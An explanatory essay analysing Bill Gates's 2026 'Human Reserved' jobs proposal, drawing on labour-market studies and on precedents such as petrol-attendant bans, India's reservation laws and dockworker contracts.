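Gates says he is "especially worried about young people". *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (Zahn, 2026) gives the unemployment rate for new graduates as 5.6%, against 4.2% for all workers. Four years earlier the two rates were nearly the same.

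AI may not explain much of this. Employ America, a research group, notes that recent graduates' position in the job market was worsening before ChatGPT, and that their unemployment rate was higher than other workers' even before the pandemic. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has also risen among young people without a degree, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. A general slowdown in hiring would hurt both groups, because many young people are looking for their first job.

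The summer of 2026 offered a cleaner test because AI was much more widely used at work by then. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) quote Gates's worry and look for signs of it. They used the monthly household survey to examine people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group is usually nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers.

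Fairlie and Wu found no spike in young graduates' unemployment, which did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. They then added graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching, whom the official rate leaves out. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

An unemployment rate counts a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) captures more of these cases because it measures exposure to AI by college major, based on the jobs each major used to lead to and how exposed those jobs are. In the version that the US Census Bureau published in September, employment among the most exposed graduates initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%. Part of the loss came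 from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

That result helps reconcile the payroll study with low unemployment. Some young people who can no longer get jobs in exposed occupations are probably finding other work on worse terms. The most important question for Gates is whether they stay in such work, which a study of their first years out of college cannot show.

### Anil Gupta's objection

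Anil Gupta, a professor of strategy at the University of Maryland, replied to Gates within a week. In *Smith’s Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates’ AI Job‑Loss Warnings* (2026), from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, he says that widespread job losses may come but that there is no evidence of them so far. US employers posted 4.2 million new jobs in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 4.0 million in the same quarter of 2019.

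Gupta is even more sceptical that the young will suffer most. He argues that they know AI tools better than mid-career workers do and cost less to employ. Advertisements aimed at people with up to a year's experience made up 8.7% of all postings at the start of 2018, 11.7% when ChatGPT launched and 12.6% at the end of 2025. He says the share would have fallen if AI were closing off entry-level work.

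His point about the whole economy agrees with nearly all the research, including the payroll study. The entry-level figures are less convincing. They cover every occupation, so more openings for junior nurses or warehouse staff could hide fewer for junior programmers. They also count advertisements rather than hires, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling. Payroll records, which count people who were actually paid, show fewer young people in the exposed occupations.

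Gupta's figures also stop at the end of 2025, before the coding tools that impressed Gates in 2026 were widely used. If AI replaces a lot of work, Gupta would favor a four-day week, which he says could absorb the loss of a fifth of human work. Workers would keep their weekly pay only if employers raised hourly pay by 25%, so the idea depends on how much of AI's gains employers share with them.

### The latest US figures

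The newest official figures are ambiguous. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News's *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

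The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 over the year because fewer people were working or looking for work. The number with jobs also fell, by about 120,000, and the share of adults in the labour force (those working or looking for work) fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. Retirement and lower immigration could explain this as easily as discouragement could, and the bureau counted only 328,000 people who had stopped looking because they thought there were no jobs.

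Graduates aged 25 and over had an unemployment rate of 2.4%, down from 2.9%. They hold many of the office jobs that Gates expects AI to take, so there is little sign that experienced office workers are already losing their jobs in large numbers. Finance may be an exception, with 129,000 fewer jobs than at its peak in May 2025, but it is also sensitive to interest rates. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links November's job losses to high interest rates and inflation.

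Economists cannot tell from monthly totals whether a job loss is permanent. To check Gates's claim that the jobs will not return, they would have to watch a recovery from a slump, and there has not been one, with unemployment at 4.0%.

### More code, but not as much more software

Employment may respond slowly, so it helps to look as well at whether faster programming is producing more software.

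*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. It counts pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to check. The average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The 246 developers who were there in both periods more than doubled their own output, so new recruits do not explain the increase. The gains depended mostly on how much each developer used AI, and the order itself added little. But reviews took longer once developers had adopted AI, and reviewers wrote more comments after the company set its target.

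A pull request is only a step towards a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked further along the process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They measured commits, the changes that programmers save as they work. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive assistants brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

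AI's effect on developers' output was smaller at the stages closer to the customer. Developers with AI started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases than those without it, MIT Sloan reports. If commits rise to 2.8 times their former level and releases to 1.3 times, each release now takes more than twice as many commits. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

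They attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as deciding what to build and testing it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. It measures how readily producers switch between the two when their relative price changes. At 0.25, halving the price of AI relative to human effort would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 19%. AI is therefore still much closer to complementing programmers than to replacing them.

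This helps explain why SIEPR finds that employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, though more slowly. The marketplace result is less reassuring, because Gates expects cheaper software to create demand that partly offsets job losses, and people are not yet using more apps. Much software never reaches an app store because companies write it for themselves, so the extra demand may be there. The human bottleneck may not last, since the study's figures show how much each generation of tools improved on the one before.

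### Robots by 2030

Gates expects robots to compete for some construction and hospitality work by the end of the decade. He thinks Americans underestimate the machines because much of the best work is happening in China. China accounted for more than half of the 542,000 new industrial robots that the International Federation of Robotics counted worldwide in 2024, which fits his view. But most of those robots repeat set movements in factories, while conditions on building sites and in hotel rooms keep changing.

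Read literally, the forecast is modest and has partly come true. Some hotels have used delivery robots since the mid-2010s, and machines already tie reinforcing steel on bridge decks. Each of these does one narrow job, whereas Gates means dexterous robots that can take on many different tasks. Besides seeing a successful demonstration, an employer needs to know how fast such a robot works and what happens when it fails.

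Gates's comparison between a $20-an-hour worker and a $10-an-hour robot works only if the robot is reasonably fast. Suppose a hotel cleaner earns $20 an hour and cleans two rooms an hour, so each room costs $10. A $10-an-hour robot that works as fast halves the cost to $5. Even if the cleaner has to redo one in four of the robot's rooms, the average cost is only $7.50. But a robot that works at half the speed costs $10 a room even if it makes no mistakes, and $11 if the cleaner has to redo one room in ten.

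The hourly cost also depends on how many hours a year the robot works. A $60,000 machine that lasts three years costs $10 an hour if it runs 2,000 hours a year, and $5 if it runs 4,000, leaving aside power and repairs. A warehouse can run it at night, but a hotel has to clean most of its rooms between checkout and check-in, so its robot would stand idle for much of the day.

Employment figures show no sign of such competition so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports little or no change in construction or in leisure and hospitality in November 2026, and manufacturing, which already uses the most robots, has added 117,000 jobs since December 2025. These totals would not show whether a robot had taken over one task on a few sites. If robots follow the pattern of office AI, contractors and hotels would hire fewer people for particular tasks well before total employment in either industry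 fell.

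## What does "Human Reserved" mean?

Gates expects that "we'll set aside certain things for only people to do", which he calls Human Reserved. These can be whole occupations or single tasks, according to Axios. If machines come to do most jobs well, he does not want cost alone to decide who does them. He leaves open who would choose the reserved work, how a country would enforce the choice, and how it would treat imports made by robots.

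The usual reason for keeping people involved in automated work is that machines make mistakes. Redmond Channel Partner points out that this reason no longer applies once the machine is reliable. Designating a job as Human Reserved therefore requires a reason that would hold even if the machine never made a mistake.

Gates used to give a different reason for keeping some of the same work human. In a 2017 Quartz interview, republished by the World Economic Forum (2017), he said he wanted automation to free people to help the elderly, teach smaller classes and support children with special needs. He said people would keep this work because it called for human empathy and understanding, which made them better at it. By March 2025, he pictured AI doing almost everything, with exceptions such as professional baseball (Fortune, 2025). The 2026 essay proposes that governments plan the exceptions.

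Reserving jobs and taxing AI tokens are separate proposals in Gates's essay, but The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* treats the tax as the means of reserving jobs. A company could pay the tax and still replace its staff. Gates asks how to stop companies from getting round the rules and using robots anyway, so he seems to have some kind of prohibition in mind.

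### The comparison with a nature reserve

Gates likes the name because it reminds him of nature reserves. HRD's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work* quotes him describing these as places "where we could put buildings and roads, but we choose not to". We leave them alone because we would lose too much by building there.

The comparison with nature reserves helps explain why a society might need a rule. One house in a forest does little damage and benefits its owner a lot, so without protection people may keep building until the forest is gone. Gates thinks competition puts employers in a similar position. A care home that wanted to keep its human staff might go out of business unless its competitors had to keep theirs too. Many nature reserves allow some grazing, fishing or tourism, and Gates would likewise allow AI into some protected professions.

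Much of the cost of protecting land falls on the landowner, or on taxpayers if the government buys the land, whereas customers pay for a reserved job for as long as the rule lasts. Suppose a childminder costs $20 an hour and a capable robot would cost $10. Parents who need 40 hours a week would pay $800 instead of $400. Rich parents might choose a person anyway, so without a subsidy the rule would mostly affect parents who needed the cheaper option. In medicine, patients' health could suffer if the government reserved diagnosis for doctors after AI had become more accurate. Gates avoids this problem in his own example by reserving only the conversation about the diagnosis.

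A lost job is also easier to restore than a lost forest. An ancient forest takes centuries to grow back, which is a good reason to protect it before anyone knows exactly what it is worth. The Next Web notes that some employers have already rehired people they had replaced, generally on worse terms. A country that automated childcare and regretted it could train new childminders, though this would take longer if no experienced ones were left to teach them. The loss is more likely to be permanent for the worker, since someone who loses a trade at 55 may retire before it comes back.

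Unlike a forest, which survives even if nobody visits it, a reserved job lasts only while people want the service. A rule that only humans could be bank tellers would not have saved the jobs lost to mobile banking, because customers no longer needed to go to the counter.

### Protecting the worker

One economic reason Gates gives for reserving some jobs is that many of the people who do them could not easily switch to another. For example, he says you can't tell a 55-year-old who has spent a whole career in construction to work in elder care "and expect them to find it fulfilling".

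Whether it makes economic sense to reserve the job depends on what else the worker could do. Suppose the construction worker earns $20 an hour and a robot could do the same work for $10. If there is no other job, using the robot and paying the worker's old wage as compensation would cost $30 an hour, compared with $20 for reserving the job. But if the worker can earn $16 an hour in a care home, the robot and a $4 top-up would cost only $14. On these figures, reserving the job saves money only if the worker's best alternative pays less than the robot's $10 an hour.

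Gates's construction worker has an alternative, but Gates objects that it would not be fulfilling. His economic reason therefore depends partly on what work means beyond pay. Gates calls employment a key source of dignity and social connection, and cites research suggesting that factory closures contributed to a rise in opioid overdose deaths in parts of the United States. A top-up would replace the worker's lost wages, but the worker would still lose their trade. But some 55-year-olds would be glad to give up heavy building work, so a rule protecting the whole occupation would also cover workers who would rather take the money.

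### Protecting the person served

Gates's other reason concerns the people who receive a service. His father died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. In the later stages, carers looked after him day and night and knew when he was hungry even if he couldn't tell them. ThePrint's *Bill Gates wants job reservation for humans in the AI era* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "No robot could or should have done it."

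Whether a robot could do a job and whether it should are separate questions. A future robot might learn to recognise hunger as well as an attentive carer does, and the claim that it couldn't would then be false. Only the claim that it shouldn't is a reason to reserve the work for people. Gates's example of a robot telling a patient that they have an incurable disease is clearer, because he accepts that there is "no technical reason" why it couldn't and adds, "Yet it shouldn't."

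He doesn't explain why it shouldn't, and seems to expect readers to share the reaction. Fong (2026), in the opinion column *The Human Reserved imperative*, interprets the point as being that a robot would strip the conversation of human dignity. A patient may also want to be with someone who understands what it is to face death. But patients differ, and many in the US already read their test results online before a doctor calls. A right to hear the news from a person would suit patients with either preference better than a ban on machines delivering it.

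Gates also lets practical need outweigh this reason. The National (2026) quotes him as saying that some countries might insist on human care for the elderly, while Japan, which has too few young people to provide it, "may welcome a care-giving robot". Some elderly people there may otherwise have no carer.

### The examples

Gates also suggested childcare and jury service in an interview with Axios, and Tech Brew lists athletes among the examples from his August interviews.

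| Work | Where Gates raised it | Why people should keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, for a worker of 55 | Essay | Hard to change trade |
| Manufacturing, for workers late in their careers | Axios interview | Hard to change trade |
| Telling patients they have an incurable disease | Essay | A person ought to do it |
| Caring for someone with Alzheimer's | Essay | A person ought to do it |
| Childcare and jury service | Axios interview | People are better suited to it |
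| Professional sport | Interviews in 2025 and 2026 | Audiences want to watch people |

Some of these jobs hardly need protection. Gates includes athletes because no one wants to watch computers play, according to Windows Central's *Bill Gates says AI may replace a lot of jobs*. If he is right, sports clubs will keep hiring people without a law requiring it. Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players since the late 1990s, and people still watch humans play.

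A rule matters more when the people affected don't get to choose between a human and a machine. A hospital decides who speaks to a patient, and a court system decides who judges a defendant. Either might prefer a cheaper machine even if the patient or defendant did not. Jury service also shows that Human Reserved is not only about employment, since jurors usually serve briefly and for little pay.

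### Permanent and temporary protection

Gates told Axios that the idea could take two forms. In the first, "forever this job is done by humans". The second would temporarily protect people who can't realistically start a new career. The essay also suggests phasing AI into some jobs "slowly over years or decades", with a commitment to preserve some of those jobs.

Permanent protection suits work that a person ought to do, such as keeping a dying patient company, because the need for it does not end when today's nurses retire. The economic reason for protecting jobs does end when the current workers retire. Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, with 25 at each age from 25 to 64, and everyone retires at 65. A government that protected everyone now aged 50 or over would cover 375 people. After five years 250 of them would still be working, and after 15 years none would. AI could take over the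 other 625 jobs as soon as it was good enough.

This kind of protection would do little for the young people Gates says he is especially worried about. A company that has to keep its older staff can still save money with AI by not recruiting, and the payroll records suggest that employers already prefer to reduce staff this way.

A gradual phase-in could help the young more if it limited how much of an occupation's work AI could do each year. Companies would still need some new recruits. But if the government planned to lift the limit eventually, those recruits would be training for jobs that might not last.

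### Teaching and mental health care

Gates would allow AI in some of the jobs he wants to protect. He told Axios that "you wouldn't want to completely ban" it in education and health care. The essay describes teaching and mental health care as a mix, in which a human is in charge and uses AI to do more. Tom's Guide's *'Human Reserved'* gives the example of a teacher who uses AI to prepare personalised lessons and see where a pupil is struggling, but does not hand the class over to an AI tutor.

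Keeping a person in charge protects the role, but not necessarily the number of jobs. Suppose a therapist can see 20 patients a week, or 40 with AI's help. A clinic with 200 patients then needs five therapists instead of ten. It would need another 200 patients to keep all ten busy, and it may find them because many people who want therapy cannot get it.

A school can't find more pupils so easily. It could use the time AI saves to teach smaller groups, as Gates hopes, or it could employ fewer teachers. To protect the number of jobs, a government would have to limit the number of pupils per teacher as well as require a teacher in every class.

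### Where the 40% comes from

Gates told Axios that in "a very extreme form" of Human Reserved, he could imagine initially reserving 40% of jobs for people, "but that's as high as I can get". Reaching even 40% was harder than he had expected. GeekWire reports that he talked it through with Claude and looked for ways to get there by sharing out the remaining work through shorter workdays and earlier retirement.

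Some accounts make the figure sound easier to achieve. The Next Web writes that at most 40% of jobs "could realistically be reserved", and Fong writes that governments "could realistically reserve up to 40 percent". Both keep the upper limit but leave out "very extreme" and "initially". "Initially" suggests the share would fall over time, perhaps as temporary protection ended.

In a country with 160 million jobs, reserving 40% would protect 64 million. The other 96 million would have no protection, but they would not necessarily disappear, since people could keep any job they were still worth hiring for.

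Neither Axios nor GeekWire gives Gates's calculation, but a simple example shows how shorter hours raise the share. Imagine a town with 1,000 workers who each work 40 hours a week. The town reserves tasks that take 9,600 hours a week, or 24% of all the work:

| Working week | People needed for the reserved work | Share of the 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 240 | 24% |
| 32 hours | 300 | 30% |
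| 24 hours | 400 | 40% |

Earlier retirement helps by reducing the number of people who need a job. If 200 older workers retire, a 30-hour week creates 320 reserved jobs, enough for 40% of the remaining 800 workers. In both cases, reserving less than a quarter of the town's work provides jobs for 40% of its workers.

At $25 an hour, a worker whose week is cut from 40 hours to 24 would earn $600 a week instead of $1,000. To make up the difference, employers would have to raise the hourly wage to about $41.67, and customers or taxpayers would probably cover much of the increase. People who retired early would need pensions for longer.

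If hourly pay stayed at $25, the town's reserved jobs would pay $240,000 a week in total, however many people shared them. But the government could collect less tax. If it took 20% of weekly earnings above $400, 240 full-time workers would pay a total of $28,800, while 400 part-time workers would pay only $16,000. Gates warns that people who work fewer hours will pay less income tax just as more people need public support.

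Shorter hours could also make some reserved work worse. Gates valued his father's carers for understanding a man who struggled to express himself, and that probably takes time with the patient. Covering all 168 hours of the week with one carer at a time takes just over four people working 40 hours each. With a 24-hour week it takes seven, and each has less time to get to know the patient.

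## Could a government reserve jobs for people?

Gates admits that he does not yet know who should decide which jobs are Human Reserved, what criteria they should use, how a government can stop companies from using robots anyway, or what happens to trade when one country lets robots make a product and another does not. He writes that these questions "will need to be worked out in public", GeekWire reports.

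Governments and unions have reserved work many times, although the essay cites none of these cases. American states have banned drivers from filling their own tanks, India has set aside certain cloth for hand weavers, and dockworkers have kept fully automated cranes out of ports. These cases are the best evidence available on what such rules cost and how long they last, but they are an imperfect guide to a world in which AI can do most jobs, because each rule covered a single trade and displaced workers could look for work in others.

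### Petrol attendants in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol took effect in 1949. According to Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026), a small station had begun to undercut larger rivals by letting drivers serve themselves, and the rivals petitioned for a ban, citing safety and jobs. The safety argument had some merit, because early pumps were harder to use and more dangerous than today's. Oregon passed its own ban in 1951.

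Self-service later became standard almost everywhere else in the country. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) reports that the share of stations offering it rose from 8% in 1972 to 80% in 1997. Using census records of individual stations, the paper estimates that self-service stations employ about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than similar full-service ones.

The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis (2012) got a similar result from a cruder comparison with neighbouring Washington, which had no ban. Oregon's stations employed 9,810 people, about 2,400 more than if Oregon had had as many station workers per resident as Washington. The office estimated that the ban added at most three to five cents to the price of a gallon.

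Oregon then allowed self-service in its rural counties in 2018, which provided a better test of the effect on prices. Melo (2024), in *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices*, compared stations there with stations in counties that kept the ban. In a summary for the Cato Institute, he reports that the change cut prices by an average of 4.4 cents a gallon. An American driver uses about 656 gallons a year, so the saving is roughly $29 a year. Melo expects a larger effect in cities and in New Jersey, where wages are higher.

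Some dispute that drivers pay more. Scott (2007), in *Fill'er Up*, concludes that bans on self-service make good sense and can bring social benefits without raising prices. The New Jersey Legislature justified its law partly by finding no conclusive evidence that self-service brings lasting savings. Melo's evidence is stronger because he observed prices in the same state before and after the rule changed.

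Oregonians buy about 1.5 billion gallons of petrol a year, so 4.4 cents a gallon costs them about $66 million. That is roughly $27,500 for each of the 2,400 extra jobs, somewhat more than a full-time minimum-wage job in Oregon paid in 2018. In return, drivers could stay in their cars in the rain.

Oregon lifted most of its ban in stages. A 2015 law allowed self-service at night in small counties, and a 2017 law allowed it at all hours in eastern ones. Since 2023, stations elsewhere have been able to offer self-service at up to half their pumps, as Missoula Current's *Self-serve gas comes to Oregon’s big cities* explains. A union predicted job losses and called the 2023 law a "blatant cash grab for large corporations", Convenience Store News reports.

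New Jersey is now the only state with a full ban on self-service gas, according to Fortune (2023). It has about 7,000 attendants, who earn around $16 an hour. The Knee Regulatory Research Center attributes the ban's survival partly to local pride and partly to support for jobs that need no experience or qualifications. The small cost to each driver probably helps too, since few people will campaign over $29 a year but attendants could lose their jobs.

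### Who decides?

Elected governments are the obvious candidates to reserve jobs for people, but TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI* (2026) also suggests sector regulators, companies that choose to offer human-only services, and customers who refuse to buy anything else.

New Jersey's elected legislators passed the ban, but established businesses had asked for it, and it protected those businesses from a cheaper competitor as well as protecting attendants. The same could happen with Human Reserved. A large accounting firm might support a rule against automated audits mainly because it would keep out start-ups.

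Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won job protections by bargaining. After a three-day strike in October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association and the port employers agreed on a contract that runs until September 2030. It bars fully automated equipment and sets conditions for partly automated machinery. The contract covers ports from Maine to Texas, so none of them can win business from another by automating fully. This removes some of the competitive pressure Gates describes. The contract's effect on jobs and freight prices is not yet known.

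Bargaining lets people who know the work decide, but it leaves out the importers and shoppers who may pay for their decision. It also works best for workers whose strikes would stop something important. Dockworkers can close a port, but a company about to replace its call centre has little to fear from a strike there.

A rule may also fail after a legislature passes it. California's legislature voted in 2023 to require a trained person in heavy driverless trucks and passed a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

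### By what criteria?

India has tried reserving work on a much larger scale. From 1967 it reserved certain manufactured goods for small firms, partly because the government believed such firms would employ more people. The rule limited the size of producers rather than their use of machines, but it had the same economic purpose as Gates's Human Reserved jobs.

*In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) reports that the list grew from 47 products to more than 1,000 by 1996. The only criterion in official documents was that small firms were able to make the product, and an expert committee later called the choices "arbitrary". A criterion that so many products can meet gives officials no reason to refuse the next industry that applies. Human Reserved would have the same problem if the only criterion were that a person could do the job.

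India removed most products from the list between 1997 and 2008, and the last in 2015. Martin and colleagues compared districts that had made many of these products with districts that had made few. The average amount of de-reservation was associated with a 6% rise in a district's manufacturing employment. Small firms already making the products shrank, but new entrants and firms that the size limit had held back grew by more. The researchers found no sign that workers had moved into informal jobs.

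The policy therefore seems to have reduced the employment it was meant to protect. The comparison can't rule out that some of the growth came at the expense of other districts. Lifting a Human Reserved rule might not create jobs, however, because the larger Indian firms still needed workers, while a firm that replaces its staff with AI may not.

Gates's two reasons for reserving work are narrower than India's test. A government could check whether workers displaced from an occupation can change jobs by tracking what those who have already lost their jobs earn two years later. It could then reserve the occupation only if most of them earned much less than before. A government can't measure whether a person, rather than an AI, should deliver bad news to a patient, so voters or their representatives would have to decide.

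### A job, a task or a decision

A government also has to choose how much of an occupation to reserve. Most jobs combine tasks that AI can do with others that it cannot, or that people would rather it did not. A loan officer, for example, meets applicants, checks documents and decides who gets the money. Suppose ten officers each spend 20 hours a week on meetings, 16 on documents and four on decisions, and AI could do all of it:

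| What the law reserves | Human hours a week | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole job | 400 | 10 |
| Meetings and decisions | 240 | 6 |
| The final decision | 40 | 1 |

Reserving the whole job protects the most employment, but it makes people keep doing paperwork that a machine could do better. Reserving only the decision costs little, but it may not achieve much. If the ten officers used to handle 20 applications each a week, the one who remains has to decide all 200, with 12 minutes for each, without having met the applicants or checked their documents. That officer will probably approve whatever the AI recommends.

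A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from conducting therapy and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and, with some conditions, notes. This division of work is close to what Gates wants in mental health care. The law is too new for anyone to know its effect on therapists' jobs or fees.

The bans on self-service petrol also reserve a task, and the job around it has shrunk. Attendants once checked oil and belts and repaired flat tyres. Basker and colleagues note that cars then became more reliable and gained warning lights, so customers needed less of this help. New Jersey's attendants still pump petrol, the one task the law protected.

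American railways employed firemen to feed the boilers of steam locomotives. Under a 1937 agreement, they also employed firemen on new diesel locomotives, which had no furnace to stoke. The unions argued that having a second person keep watch made trains safer. In the 1960s an arbitration board let the railways phase out most firemen on freight trains and in yards, largely by not replacing those who left. The arrangement protected many existing workers until they retired, as Gates's temporary version would, but the railways paid for three decades of work they considered unnecessary.

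Reserving one task in the middle of a process can also be expensive, because the work has to pass from machine to person and back. Reserving a self-contained piece of work, such as an entire conversation with a patient, would cost less.

### How can a government stop cheating?

The bans on self-service petrol are easy to enforce because anyone can see who is pumping. At the stations Basker and colleagues studied between 1977 and 1992, fewer than 5% of pumps were self-service where a ban applied, compared with 70% elsewhere. Some of those few may have been legal exceptions, such as pumps for company fleets.

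New Jersey fines a station $50 to $250 for a first offence and up to $500 for each later one, and each day counts as a separate offence, according to Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023). At $16 an hour, a station that employs one attendant for 12 hours a day would save $192 a day by breaking the law, much less than the maximum fine. But a station that needs two attendants around the clock would save $768 a day, more than the maximum fine. A fixed fine can be too small to deter a large business, although a well-known company also has its reputation to consider. Deminski (2026) complains in *More Buc-ee’s opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason* that Buc-ee's, a Texas chain of very large travel stops, has stayed out of New Jersey because of the ban.

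India's handloom law avoids this problem by fining offenders for each machine they use. The law, which took effect in 1986 according to India Code's *The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* (1985), lets only hand weavers make certain textiles, including some saris, towels and blankets. A factory that makes them on power looms faces a fine of 10,000 to 25,000 rupees per loom, or about $100 to $260.

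Cheating is harder to spot here than at a petrol station because a buyer may not be able to tell machine-made cloth from handmade. One district in Tamil Nadu has had an enforcement unit since 1998, and its chief administrator was still warning power-loom owners to obey the act in July 2026, Apparel Resources reports. The administrator mentioned prison terms of up to three months. But Apparel Resources had earlier reported that the government proposed removing prison terms for a range of offences under the act, and those amendments took effect on June 16, according to TaxHeal's *The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985 (22 of 1985)* (2026).

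India's handloom law has lasted 40 years, but the country's handloom censuses show that the number of workers fell from about 6.5 million in 1995–96 to 3.5 million in 2019–20. More workers might have left without the law, but it could not make customers buy handmade cloth or make weavers' children take up the trade.

Office work would be harder to police than cloth. A contract drafted by AI looks like one drafted by a paralegal, and the software may run on a server abroad. Inspectors could compare a firm's output with its payroll and ask how five paralegals had produced the work of 50. The firm might reply that the paralegals had used AI as an assistant, which Gates would allow in some protected professions. Illinois can impose fines of up to $10,000 for each violation of its limits on AI therapy, but people there can still discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot.

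A company could also obey the rule and still replace its staff by giving the work to customers. Petrol stations did this by having drivers fill their own tanks. Basker and colleagues list cash machines, airport kiosks and supermarket self-checkouts as further examples. A law that only people may scan groceries would not protect cashiers from self-checkout, because the shopper is a person. The law would have to require a paid employee, as New Jersey's does for pumping petrol.

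### What happens to trade?

New Jersey's ban on self-service could last without protection from foreign competition because nobody can import the service of filling a car's tank, though drivers can fill up across the state border. Childcare, nursing and jury service also need someone physically present.

Goods are different because they can be imported. After India opened its markets in 1991, its small firms had to compete with imports of the products the government had reserved for them, which was one reason officials began to reconsider the policy. It kept out large Indian manufacturers but not foreign ones. It may also have held back exports of labour-intensive goods, even though large firms could enter if they promised to export most of their output.

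Suppose a country reserves shoemaking jobs for people. A pair costs $80 to produce there and $65 in a country that uses robots. A $15 tariff would protect sales at home, and shoppers would pay for it. It would not help exports, because buyers in other countries could still choose the $65 pair.

Customs officers would also need to know how a factory abroad had made the shoes. The US already bans imports made with forced labour, and the European Union has begun charging for the carbon emitted in making imports such as steel and cement. Both policies depend on records from foreign factories, and a tariff on robot-made goods would too. Trading partners might also retaliate against such a tariff.

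Services that people buy online do not pass through customs. If one country reserved bookkeeping for people, a small business could upload its receipts to an automated service in another. Gates's proposal is therefore most practical for work that has to happen in person, including the care his father received, and much less so for manufacturing, another of his examples.

### Etzioni's objection

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Gates in a GeekWire column. He rejects the token tax, doubts the plan for new institutions, and describes Human Reserved jobs as Gates's "best idea but his most privileged one".

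Etzioni accepts only one of the two reasons for reserving work. He agrees that some moments should involve a human, such as when patients learn they have an incurable disease. But he says that protecting a job because its holders have nowhere else to go saves it only for a while and makes the service more expensive.

His main objection is that the rule "assumes there's a human being available". Etzioni points out that median pay for American care aides is only $34,900 a year, and that government forecasters expect about 765,000 openings a year until 2034. A third of home care aides are immigrants, and tighter immigration enforcement threatens that supply. Gates's father had his carers because someone could afford them, and Etzioni argues that if the law reserves care jobs for humans and there are too few carers, the families who can pay most will get them.

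Most of those openings arise because aides leave, so the figure is better evidence of high turnover than of unfilled posts. But Oregon's petrol stations do support his argument. Owners there said attendants were so hard to find that some stations could not stay open, according to East Oregonian's *Q&A*. Drivers in remote areas rang the motoring organisation AAA because the only station in town had closed for the night and a rule meant to guarantee service from a person barred them from serving themselves.

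Gates's best reply is that the number of available carers can grow. The job losses he expects would leave more people looking for work, and a government could raise aides' pay to attract them. Etzioni himself argued in WIRED nine years ago that displaced workers should move into caregiving, and that this would need substantial funding. Allowing robots wouldn't end the inequality either. Rich families would still hire people, poorer families would get machines, and competition from cheap robots would hold down aides' pay.

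This reply works only if the government pays for the extra care and displaced workers want to provide it. They may not want to, since Gates says that a 55-year-old builder would not find elder care fulfilling. And while unemployment is as low as it is now, a ban on care robots would be more like Oregon's petrol station rules than a response to the future Gates expects.

Etzioni would rather use AI "in the hours nobody is paid to cover". He describes an 85-year-old woman living alone whose AI companion, ElliQ, talks to her about eight times a day and encourages her to drink water and keep moving. He sits on the board of ElliQ's maker, so he has an interest in the idea, but it does avoid leaving her without any company. He also wants the government to fund more aides and top up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs.

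A government could combine the two positions by requiring a minimum amount of human care instead of banning machines, but the requirement would fail if nobody paid for the staff. The US tried something similar in 2024, when it ordered nursing homes to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. The homes objected that they could not find or afford the staff, and in 2025 Congress blocked enforcement until 2034.

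### Who pays the difference?

Suppose an elderly woman needs 30 hours of care a week, or 1,560 hours a year. The median aide's salary is equivalent to about $17 an hour. A capable care robot does not yet exist, but suppose one costs $10 an hour, like the robot in Gates's comparison. In the last three rows of this table, the government covers everything above the cost of using the robot alone:

| Rule | Total cost a year | Family pays | Taxpayers pay |
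|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, robot does everything | $15,600 | $15,600 | $0 |
| All care reserved, aide earns $17 | $26,520 | $26,520 | $0 |
| All care reserved, aide earns $17, with subsidy | $26,520 | $15,600 | $10,920 |
| All care reserved, aide earns $25, with subsidy | $39,000 | $15,600 | $23,400 |
| 10 hours a week reserved, aide earns $25, with subsidy | $23,400 | $15,600 | $7,800 |

Without a subsidy, reserving all the care costs the family an extra $10,920 a year. A family with only $15,600 to spend can buy about 18 hours a week instead of 30, which illustrates Etzioni's objection. New Jersey's drivers may tolerate $29 a year, but families would notice a bill this large and have good reason to campaign against the rule.

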